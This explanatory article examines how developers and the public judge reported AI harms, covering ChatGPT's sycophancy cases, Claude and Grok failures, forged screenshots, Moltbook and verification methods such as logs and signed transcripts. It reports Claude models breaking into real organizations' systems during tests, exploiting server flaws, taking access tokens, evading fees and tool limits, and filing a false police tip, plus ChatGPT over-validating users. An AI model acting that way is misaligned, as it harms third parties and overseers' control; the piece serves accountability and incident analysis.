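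HiPP's staff left a warning unread in a mailbox, but the sender got no assurance that anyone was reading it. A user who believes such an assurance has little reason to contact the company directly. Brooks did so anyway, but most people in his position probably wouldn't.

In fairness to the support staff, a long, distressed message about secret mathematics can easily look like the work of a crank. Someone who has just come out of a delusion may sound unreliable while giving an accurate account. But unlike a food company that receives an odd letter without the jar, OpenAI could have compared Brooks's excerpts with its own log. According to Adler, it also had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could detect ChatGPT validating Brooks too much, but nothing connected them to the people who could act.

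Adler, a public critic of AI companies, did not have OpenAI's internal records, so he could show what support staff wrote but not why. OpenAI did not dispute Adler's findings in its statement to Nolan in October. It said the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. It did not mention the replies Brooks had received.

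Nobody knows how common such cases are. Nolan cites at least 17 reported instances of people falling into delusions after long chatbot conversations. The same month, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 people. The number of people ChatGPT has harmed could be far from either figure, because the 17 are only the cases that became public and the 560,000 must include many people whose illness had nothing to do with a chatbot. The Rainforest Journalism Fund notes that OpenAI has also warned that its estimate may change significantly.

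### Complaints that Claude had got worse

In August 2025, a growing number of users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the model to save money. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that it had reversed a software rollout that had lowered the quality of one model, Claude Opus 4.1, for a little over two days.

That explanation was true but incomplete. On September 17 the company published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which described overlapping bugs:

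- From August 5, some requests to a model called Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. On August 29 a routine change to the way servers shared their work made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
- From August 25, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong in an answer. People who had asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
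- Also from August 25, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, the software sometimes overlooked the most probable token.

The users were right that Claude had got worse, though probably not when they blamed cost-cutting. Anthropic said it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders had only the company's word for this. The bugs could have caused the symptoms on their own.

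Anthropic knew about the complaints but, for most of the six weeks, did not know the cause. The bugs produced different symptoms on different servers, so the reports didn't point to one fault. The company's quality tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change made that day.

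A company that has fixed one real fault is likely to assume that the remaining complaints are left over from it. Anthropic could have tested that assumption by checking whether people were still reporting new bad answers after the fix.

### Grok's altered instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball. The next day xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

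If xAI's account is right, this case is the closest of these to tampering. But whoever changed the prompt had access to xAI's systems, whereas a stranger can poison bottles in a shop without access to the factory. A better comparison is the cyanide in McNeil's unlocked laboratories, where the question was how many employees could reach it. xAI did not name the person responsible or publish a record of the change, so nobody outside the company could check its account.

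The company had also been warned in February 2025, when users discovered that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. So by May the company had known for almost three months that one person could alter what Grok told the public. It promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team, only after the second episode. Even if an outsider or a rogue employee was behind a bad prompt, xAI was still at fault for lacking those checks.

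xAI's explanation of the next failure changed within days. On July 8, Grok publicly praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI said it was removing the posts, and on July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts," partly blaming the people who had goaded it. On July 12 the company apologized and blamed its own software update. For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok prone to echo other people's posts on X, including extremist ones. The instructions responsible told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

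Musk's explanation was partly true, since some users did try to provoke Grok. But users had tried before, and the update explains why their attempts worked so well that day. A developer that stops investigating once it finds a provocative prompt may never look for the change that made the prompt effective.

### Failures that no outsider had reported

In 2026, Anthropic found several failures in its own logs before anyone complained. On July 30, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

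The search behind that disclosure had missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 logs from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering logs to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, staff discovered that other tests had also been connected, and they found the fourth break-in in those logs.

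Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million logs, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four break-ins and nothing else at least as severe. Using Claude to look for its own misbehavior is an obvious weakness, although no team of people could have read 9.2 million logs in a few weeks. The fact that Claude found all four known cases again is some reassurance.

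#### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On September 28, nineteen days after publishing that result, Anthropic found a less serious but more embarrassing failure. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had filled in the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information about unsolved killings. It reached the site on July 18 at 11:27 p.m. during an automated exercise in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out.

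Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a tip form with the name and contact fields empty. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page gave no description of a perpetrator.

Anthropic's instructions for the exercise barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. According to the company's report, the instructions "did not rule out form submissions," so anyone could have seen the gap before the exercise began.

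The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department first heard about it from Anthropic on October 7 and then found it in the site's records. A note in Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the two sides met that day. Anthropic made the case public on October 9.

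The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and then another nine to tell the police. It says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete.

Nine days is not long for a full investigation, but the police only needed to know that they should disregard an anonymous tip from the night of July 18. Anthropic could have told them by phone on September 28. The tip was already in the spam folder, so the extra days did no harm, but Anthropic could not have known that until it asked.

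According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If the site had accepted it, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist. The consequences were small partly because the police department's filter caught the tip, and possibly because of luck.

#### The other actions in the October report

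Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude's unintended actions into four categories. Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool.

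Bot Mutiny describes several of the cases. In one, the model Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to get the script's own code, and then used a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. During a statistics project, it also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the required fee.

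Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence," in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That fits the university tool and the unpaid fee, but not the police tip, because nothing was blocking that task. The tip would have given the police the same false lead whatever Claude intended. Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but that this view may change with further analysis.

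Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact." Readers can only partly check this because Anthropic has not named the affected organizations, citing security and the organizations' requests. The exception is Philadelphia, where police confirmed the date of the tip and that it went no further. The Straits Times listed the White House as one of the affected organizations, but Anthropic had said only that it briefed the White House.

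Anthropic shut down the exercise that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works, a broad restriction for failures it considers minor. Its new safeguards blocked every case in the report when the company tested them. This is weak evidence that they will stop future failures, because engineers already knew about those cases when they built the safeguards, and the next failure may look different.

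Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, found it "encouraging" that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but said they showed the need for independent verification. Google was less forthcoming. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge, Google's Gemini model guessed passwords and other credentials to get into three real companies' websites during a security test in May 2026, and Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. Outsiders don't know when Google's staff noticed, so they can't tell how long the company knew before disclosing it.

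### Lawsuits over suicide and delusion

Chatbot companies contest the allegations in the injury lawsuits against them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied in court that it had caused his death. It said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

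Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give terrible answers in between, especially in long conversations, where OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken. If a distressed teenager can get around a safeguard, the safeguard itself may be defective.

Seven more suits followed in November. Brooks and two others sued over harm to themselves, and the other four suits concerned people who had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward help.

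In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI admits that testers had doubts, which supports part of that allegation. But a tester's remark that a model feels slightly off is far less serious than a warning that it could contribute to someone's death. The admission also concerns one update that was live for a few days, while the lawsuits cover much longer periods of use.

Proving that a chatbot caused a death is harder than proving what it wrote. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. On April 25, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him. Its first replies appeared to encourage him, but then its safety filters took effect and it urged him to get help. Police shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a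 knife. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update the same day, but that could be a coincidence, since Taylor was already ill and his delusion had begun earlier. Even if his conversation is genuine, it might not show whether a better chatbot would have saved him.

In late 2026 many of these claims remained unresolved. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida did so in June, and that the company was also facing more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections." Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, and Google, which has close ties to it, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. The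 settlements spared the families a trial, but no jury will decide whether their claims were true.

A company facing such a suit has good reason to avoid public admissions, because the plaintiffs can quote them in court. Outsiders can't distinguish this caution from honest disagreement. For example, OpenAI's statement about Brooks, made only weeks before he sued, didn't mention the support replies, but that doesn't show that lawyers had removed them. Access to the company's internal messages might settle the question.

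Lawsuits are a weaker excuse for delaying a repair. U.S. federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove that the original product was defective. California's courts, where Brooks and the other November plaintiffs filed, do allow it in some product cases. Johnson & Johnson sealed its Tylenol bottles years before it settled with the victims' families.

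## When have false claims of AI harm been believed?

False claims about AI take at least three forms: a forged output, a test or thought experiment retold as a real event, and a genuine output shared without the prompt that led to it. Journalists or AI experts have believed claims of each kind. It is much harder to find a developer that withdrew a product because of such a claim. In the clearest case of a developer acting on a false alarm, the developer's own software raised the alarm.

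### Real and forged answers from Google

On May 14, 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These short summaries, which a language model writes from high-ranking web pages, appear above the ordinary search results. Within about a week, according to Quartz, people were sharing screenshots of strange and sometimes dangerous answers.

Some of the answers were real. One recommended mixing nontoxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off, and another recommended eating at least one rock a day. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) traced the glue to an 11-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit and the rocks to The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google later explained that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat or written seriously about it. A geological software company had republished the joke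 on its website, and Google's AI summary relied on that page.

Outsiders confirmed some of the errors themselves. A Platformer reporter got the advice about rocks (*Google’s AI search setback*). The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell got an answer saying Barack Obama was a Muslim president, and Google promised to fix it, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The answer cited a chapter in an academic book that had only described the false theory.

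Google said that other answers had never appeared, including ones about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression.

| Answer in the screenshot | Did Google show it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Put glue in pizza sauce | Yes | Google admitted it |
| Eat a rock a day | Yes | Google admitted it; Platformer's reporter got a similar answer |
| Obama was a Muslim president | Yes | Mitchell found it; Google said it was fixing it |
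| Put gasoline in spaghetti | Unclear | Platformer reported it; Google's explanation did not mention it |
| Jump off the Golden Gate Bridge if depressed | No | Google's denial |
| Dogs are always safe in a hot car | No | Google's denial |
| Smoking is fine during pregnancy | No | Google's denial |

#### Which news outlets fell for the fakes

The New York Times first reported the Golden Gate Bridge answer as real. It corrected the article on May 24, after a Google spokeswoman said that somebody had faked the result.

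Neowin's *Google's new AI Overviews in Search are already generating major factual errors* reported the answer about a dog in a hot car as real. The site later added Google's statement that some examples were doctored or could not be reproduced, but it left that answer in the story without telling readers it was fake. Quartz reported the bridge answer as real in the same article that quoted Google's denial.

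The fakes were convincing partly because they copied the way the real answers went wrong. The fake bridge answer cited a Reddit user, and the real glue advice had come from Reddit. The fake hot-car answer seemed to rely on the lyrics of a nonexistent Beatles song, much as the real advice about rocks relied on satire. A reporter who checked only whether an answer fitted the known fault would have believed both fakes.

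The New York Times described users trying to outdo one another by sharing screenshots of the most outlandish response, and some of them doctored the results. These fakes imitated earlier reports, as most of the Pepsi syringe claims did, but in this case the earlier reports were true.

#### How good was Google's denial?

Google published no records to support its denial. It encouraged people who saw the screenshots to run the searches themselves, but that was a poor test by then. Google had made more than a dozen technical changes and removed some answers, so a real answer could have disappeared too. Platformer's reporter had seen the advice about rocks himself and had already found that it no longer came up.

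The company's first statement had a similar weakness, because it mentioned doctored examples together with ones Google "couldn't reproduce," some of which may have been real.

Google's denial was still fairly credible. Google named three topics instead of dismissing everything, and it admitted that the equally ridiculous glue and rock answers were real. It could also check what its systems had returned.

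Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) records an attempt by X users to debunk the smoking answer. Their note called the screenshot altered and linked to health agencies that advise against smoking in pregnancy. The links would have helped anyone who took the answer's advice seriously, but they did not show that the screenshot was fake, because an AI could have given an answer that contradicted medical advice.

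#### The response to "faked screenshots"

Google wrote that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots." The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* misreported this as a claim that most of the shared screenshots were fake. The Decoder also pointed out that only a thorough, neutral investigation could confirm or refute Google's account of its errors.

Other writers were unsympathetic. PC Gamer's *Those erroneous search results were just the AI doing its job* mocked the explanation. Platformer accepted that many of the most viral screenshots were fake but thought this was "beside the point," because the real answers had made almost any screenshot plausible. It also rejected Google's defense that the errors came from uncommon queries, arguing that plenty of people want to know how to make cheese stick to pizza.

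Platformer was right about Google's reputation, but anyone deciding what to repair needs to know which answers were real. An engineer who believed the bridge screenshot would look for a fault in how the system handles questions about suicide, when the real faults involved jokes and misread sources.

Google also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers only the harmful or obscene material Google found, not every wrong answer.

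#### What the episode cost

The reports may have led Google to show the feature much less often, at least for a while. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, cites an estimate by the marketing firm BrightEdge that the share of searches showing an overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the estimate, saying BrightEdge's set of searches was unrepresentative. The New York Times reported in *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) that, a few weeks after Google used six sample questions to show off the feature, only one of them still produced an overview.

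The real errors were reason enough to show fewer overviews, so the reduction is not good evidence that Google overreacted to the fakes. Google did tighten its rules for health questions, the subject of two of the three fakes it listed, but it didn't say why.

The forgeries could have hurt people directly. The advice in one screenshot, that dogs are safe in hot cars, is equally bad whether or not Google produced it, and news sites repeated it to readers who had never seen the original post.

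Publicity also prolonged one real error. Roytburg reports that in June, The Verge found Google still recommending glue on pizza, but now citing a Business Insider article about the error. Anyone who first saw the glue answer that month could have been seeing a result of the news coverage.

AI Overviews still make enough mistakes for a fake one to be believable. In 2026 the AI startup Oumi tested them for The New York Times and found false information in about one in ten, according to TechSpot. More than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them, according to the Times' article in the Miami Herald. So a mismatch between an answer and its cited source isn't evidence that a screenshot is forged.

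### Forged messages from Anthropic and OpenAI

In January 2026, a screenshot spread on X that appeared to show Claude telling a user that Anthropic had banned them and reported them to the authorities. Anthropic said the message was fake, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real*.

The forger, like those who faked Google's answers, borrowed from real events. Anthropic does ban accounts and report child sexual abuse material that users upload. By its own count, it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and later reversed about 1,700 bans on appeal. Some customers had also described sudden bans in public. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a programmer who paid €220 a month recalls getting an error message in the middle of a project that read "this organization has been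 disabled." That message was much plainer than the forged one and did not mention the police.

BleepingComputer's summary went further than its headline, saying that Anthropic had denied banning legitimate accounts. But the 1,700 successful appeals suggest that Anthropic had banned some. Readers could easily take the exposure of one forged message as proof that complaints about wrongful bans were false too.

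The harm from this fake is hard to measure. It may have worried customers who had done nothing wrong, and it gave Anthropic a reason to doubt the next person who posted a screenshot of a ban, making it harder for that person to get help if the ban was real.

#### The "Russian troll" who ran out of credit

A forgery can also come from someone who really was using the model. On June 18, 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from ChatGPT. It contained an instruction in Russian to argue for Donald Trump and seemed to show that the account's operator had run out of credit for OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Many readers concluded that the operator was a Russian propagandist.

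OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) explains that the message could not have come from OpenAI's models. Somebody had apparently written it by hand, got the model's name wrong and made mistakes in the code. OpenAI thought the writer was probably in the United States.

But the same person had used OpenAI's models to write earlier replies on X. The main instruction was to be argumentative, and the subjects ranged from motorcycles to whether the earth is flat. One published reply also contained an insult about a person's mental capacity that the model had not written, so somebody must have added it afterward. Anyone who blamed ChatGPT for the insult would have been wrong, even though the model had written replies for the account.

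The original post got five reposts and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times as far, so most people who saw the story saw someone else's description or screenshot. Journalists began asking OpenAI about it. OpenAI banned the hoaxer's account but did not restrict its model for other users.

### Moltbook and the missing prompts

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, which are programs that can carry out tasks for a person. People are only supposed to watch. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the agents' posts included talk of overthrowing humans and the tenets of a new religion called Crustafarianism. The prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site incredible and later "a dumpster fire."

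Humans were behind much of what alarmed people about Moltbook. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's finding that people posing as bots had posted many of the viral comments. Bots did write some posts, but their owners had set them up and told them how to behave. *Moltbook hype unravels* (Business Today, 2026) made the finding sound more sweeping, with a headline calling the viral posts "human-written, not AI." As with Google's screenshots, this retelling of the debunking left out what was real, in this case the posts that bots wrote.

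Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, found that he could post as any agent on Moltbook and edit anyone's posts. Moltbook claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database. Nagli said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If Moltbook's total included those accounts, they made up more than half of it.

Three quite different things could lie behind a post about overthrowing humanity:

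- A person wrote it and posted it under an agent's name, which is forgery.
- An agent wrote it because its owner had asked for something like it. The words are genuine, but they say more about the owner than about the model.
- An agent wrote it after being told only to post something. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that he would expect this, because the models have learned from both Reddit and science fiction about AI.

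A developer should not ignore the last kind just because the post sounds like a cliché. Many of these agents ran on their owners' computers and could open files and send messages, so it would be worth checking whether any had acted on what they wrote.

*The Moltbook Illusion (2026)*, a study of the site Moltbook, concludes that the story of agents becoming conscious was mainly human-driven, though it reached the public through AI agents. Human influence was strongest in the posts that people took as signs of consciousness. The study also found some activity that seemed autonomous, but it was less dramatic.

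People bought a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose appeal comes from a joke or a trend, on the idea that the AIs were sentient, and its price rose 1,800%. Anyone who bought near the top took a big risk because of posts that a person may have written.

Moltbook did have a serious security fault, unrelated to any robot uprising. The site had exposed login credentials, email addresses and private messages, and 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of the agents. Nagli helped Moltbook fix the problems he found. An agent's owner had much more reason to worry about stolen credentials than about Crustafarianism, but a reader who dismissed the whole affair as a hoax could have missed the security problem.

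#### Words missing from the same screen

An answer can also mislead when people read only part of it. The New York Times described a Google result with instructions in bold type to clean washing machines with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar," which can create toxic chlorine gas when combined. The instruction to use one and then the other was in smaller type. Someone who shared only the bold words would have made the advice look worse than it was, but Google still had a problem to fix, because a user in a hurry could also read only those words.

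### A drone that never killed anyone

In 2023 a U.S. Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone killed its human operator for getting in the way of its mission. After the story spread, Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the test was a thought experiment, not an actual simulation. The Air Force also denied running such a test.

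Hamilton presented a hypothetical scenario as a simulation, and some people who repeated the story left out that it was simulated, so it sounded as if a drone had killed a real person. His rank as a colonel made the story more believable than an anonymous screenshot would have been.

The false claim mostly harmed public understanding. An engineer can reasonably worry that a system will remove whatever blocks its goal, and a thought experiment is a fair way to explain that worry, but it can't show that any system has done so. People who heard the correction may also have become too ready to dismiss the worry.

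Nor is "it was only a test" always a good reason to relax, since Claude's break-ins at real organizations happened during tests.

### Have developers overreacted?

None of these fabrications is known to have led a developer to withdraw a model. Google cut back a feature that had real faults, Anthropic denied a forged message, and OpenAI banned the hoaxer. This may be because developers can often check their own records, or because they would rather doubt bad news than act on it.

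Some overreactions would also be hard to detect. A developer that made its chatbot more cautious after a forged screenshot might not announce the change, and users would notice only that it had stopped answering certain questions. So the lack of known cases is weak evidence that developers handle fakes well.

#### Belo's suspended accounts

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, posted Anthropic's email on X. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the email, in which Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected many signals of policy violations and that its team had reviewed them "to validate our system's findings." Anthropic did not say in the email which rule Belo had broken, and Molina said he had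 no idea.

Belo's staff lost their past conversations with Claude and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. The company could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours, according to Business Today's *"Never put all your eggs in one basket," fintech CTO warns* (2026).

Business Today attributes the "false positive" explanation to Anthropic, but NDTV attributes the words to Molina, who wrote "apparently." An error is still the most likely explanation, since Anthropic restored the whole company's accounts within a day. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, an entry in its incident monitor, goes too far in treating the restoration as confirmation, because Anthropic could have had other reasons, including the bad publicity.

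If Anthropic's email was accurate, its staff reviewed the evidence and still got the decision wrong. A reviewer who sees only the messages flagged by a program may uphold the flag without learning what the customer was doing. Even if one employee had broken a rule, Anthropic could have suspended that person and let the others keep working, or at least let them retrieve their conversations.

Anthropic (2026) has published figures that put the case in context:

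| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | about 3% | about 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate, or its staff may have become more willing to admit mistakes. We can't tell from these figures how many bans were wrong, because about 96% of banned accounts never led to an appeal. Many of those accounts probably belonged to spammers or fraudsters who knew why they had lost access, but some may have been held by customers who gave up.

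Molina could get attention in a way most customers can't. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) says nobody can tell whether his viral post led Anthropic to restore the accounts. Other users replied that they had been submitting the same form for months without success. Nobody has checked their stories, and some of these users may have deserved their bans.

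## How can a developer check whether its model produced the reported output?

To check a screenshot, a developer should usually look for a log of the conversation on its own servers, which is better evidence than the image. But logs expire, and a log that omits the model's hidden instructions may not explain a strange answer. The developer should preserve its records first and rerun the prompt last, once it knows exactly what to run.

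### From the complaint to the log

The developer's most urgent job is to stop its own systems from deleting anything. When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, it disappears from the account at once and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI can keep it longer for security or legal reasons, but its support staff can't restore it for the user. A frightened or ashamed user may delete a conversation before complaining, so some of the 30 days may already have passed.

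The developer should also save whatever it might change while fixing the problem, including the model version and the system prompt. If the model read a web page, someone needs to copy that page before its owner edits it. The user can help by keeping the conversation and sending the original image, since a copy from social media may be cropped or missing its date.

Next the developer has to identify the product. Many apps run on another company's model under their own name, so the logo on the screen may not show whose model wrote the answer. The date matters too, because a user who remembers "last Tuesday" may be off by a day, and the developer may have released a new version in between. Sidhu and colleagues mention a simple remedy of marking each date in an incident report as known, estimated or unknown.

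With an account and an approximate time, the developer can look for the log, but it may find several versions of the same conversation. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, point out that users can ask for a new answer, edit an earlier question or delete messages, and each change can start a new branch. An investigator who reads only the branch now on the user's screen could miss the disputed answer.

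#### What the user didn't see

A conversation log often leaves out much of what shaped the answer. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigators need the system prompt, any outside information the model received, and separate records from the filters and other software around the model, as well as the user's messages and the model's replies. They also need the model version, the temperature and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices.

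One of their examples shows why the surrounding software matters. A customer-service agent normally looks up a person's orders before giving advice, but sometimes the order system rejects the request because it has received too many, and the agent gives generic advice instead. An investigator who has only the conversation might blame the model for a problem caused by the failed lookup.

An honest user might report that ChatGPT gave a bizarre answer in a temporary chat, believing that the chat used no saved information. Temporary chats don't create new memories, but OpenAI says they can still use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins unless the user turns personalization off.

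Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If the developer stored that reasoning, it can show where the model misread something or made a false assumption. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so investigators can treat it as a lead but not as proof.

#### Comparing the log with the transcript

If the recorded words match the reported ones, the investigator should read the messages before the disputed answer to see whether the user asked for those exact words, pasted them in or set up a story. If the words differ, the reported output may be forged, but there are other possible explanations. The user's browser may have translated the page, a filter may have removed an answer after the user had seen part of it, or the investigator may be looking at the wrong branch of the conversation.

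If a developer searches complete logs for the right account and day and doesn't find the answer, that is strong evidence that its model did not write it. A failed search is weak evidence if the log could have expired, and no evidence if the conversation is older than the retention period.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Users and developers can produce several kinds of evidence, here in rough order from weakest to strongest:

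| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The reported words | Anyone can edit the page first or crop out the prompt | Yes |
| Screen recording | More of the conversation | The user can edit the page before recording | Yes |
| Shared link | Text that comes from the developer's own site | It may omit messages or memories, and the page can change later | Yes, for major chatbots |
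| Account export | Many conversations, often with times | The user can edit the file | Yes, for major chatbots |
| Server log | A record the user can't alter | The developer controls it, and it may be incomplete | Yes, until it expires |
| Signed output | Proof that nobody has changed the text since | Genuine words can still lack context | As prototypes |

The middle of the order depends on the case. An export usually contains more than a shared link, but a user can change it in any text editor. It is stronger evidence if the investigator watches the user request and download it. A screen recording is stronger if the user reloads the page on camera. Reloading normally fetches the text from the server again and removes simple edits, though a determined forger could still rig the browser.

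Xing and colleagues are skeptical of shared links because the page often depends on data that the developer can change. The developer could edit or remove a conversation after someone shared it. For a journalist, a link is still much better evidence than a screenshot, since most hoaxers can't put text on OpenAI's website themselves. But a hoaxer can get a chatbot to write the text and then share the link, so a link proves where the text came from but not why the chatbot wrote it.

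#### Signed transcripts

Xing and colleagues designed a record that neither side could quietly alter. It uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from a piece of text that change if anyone alters even one character. The system calculates a hash for each question and its answer together, and includes the previous pair's hash in the calculation. If someone later edits an answer, that pair's hash no longer matches the one used to calculate the next.

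The system then combines the hashes from all branches and conversations into one code for the whole account. The user and the company both sign that code with secret digital keys, so the company can't later deny accepting the record and the user can't rewrite it. A user who wants to show someone part of a conversation gets a separate signed copy of that part.

In tests with 21 kilobytes of text, the signatures and hashes added only 0.9% to the storage, and the main operations took at most a few milliseconds. This overhead is unlikely to deter companies. But the system tested was a prototype, and a developer that expects lawsuits may be reluctant to sign evidence that could be used against it.

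A signed transcript could still mislead, because the system keeps each answer with its question but lets a user leave out earlier messages that explain both. Most people would also keep sharing unsigned screenshots, so a forged ban notice from Claude might have spread just as fast even if real ones had carried signatures, although a reporter would have known to ask for the signed version.

Signatures also can't show which model wrote the text. *Sable* (2026) notes that a customer of a hosted model receives text "and nothing else," so they can't tell whether the company used a cheaper version than it advertised. The paper proposes a mathematical proof that the text came from a particular model, prompt and seed. Anyone could check the proof later without having the model.

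Such proofs require a lot of computation. Earlier systems took up to about fifteen minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and today's leading models are probably far larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) is another attempt to reduce the computation needed. In an injury case, the simpler signed transcript would usually be enough, because a family mainly wants to know what the chatbot wrote. The proofs would help more with suspicions like those in August 2025 that Anthropic had weakened Claude.

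### When there is no log

How long a log lasts depends on how the person used the model. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations stay in the account until the user deletes them, so the user can often supply a record years later. For temporary chats, OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

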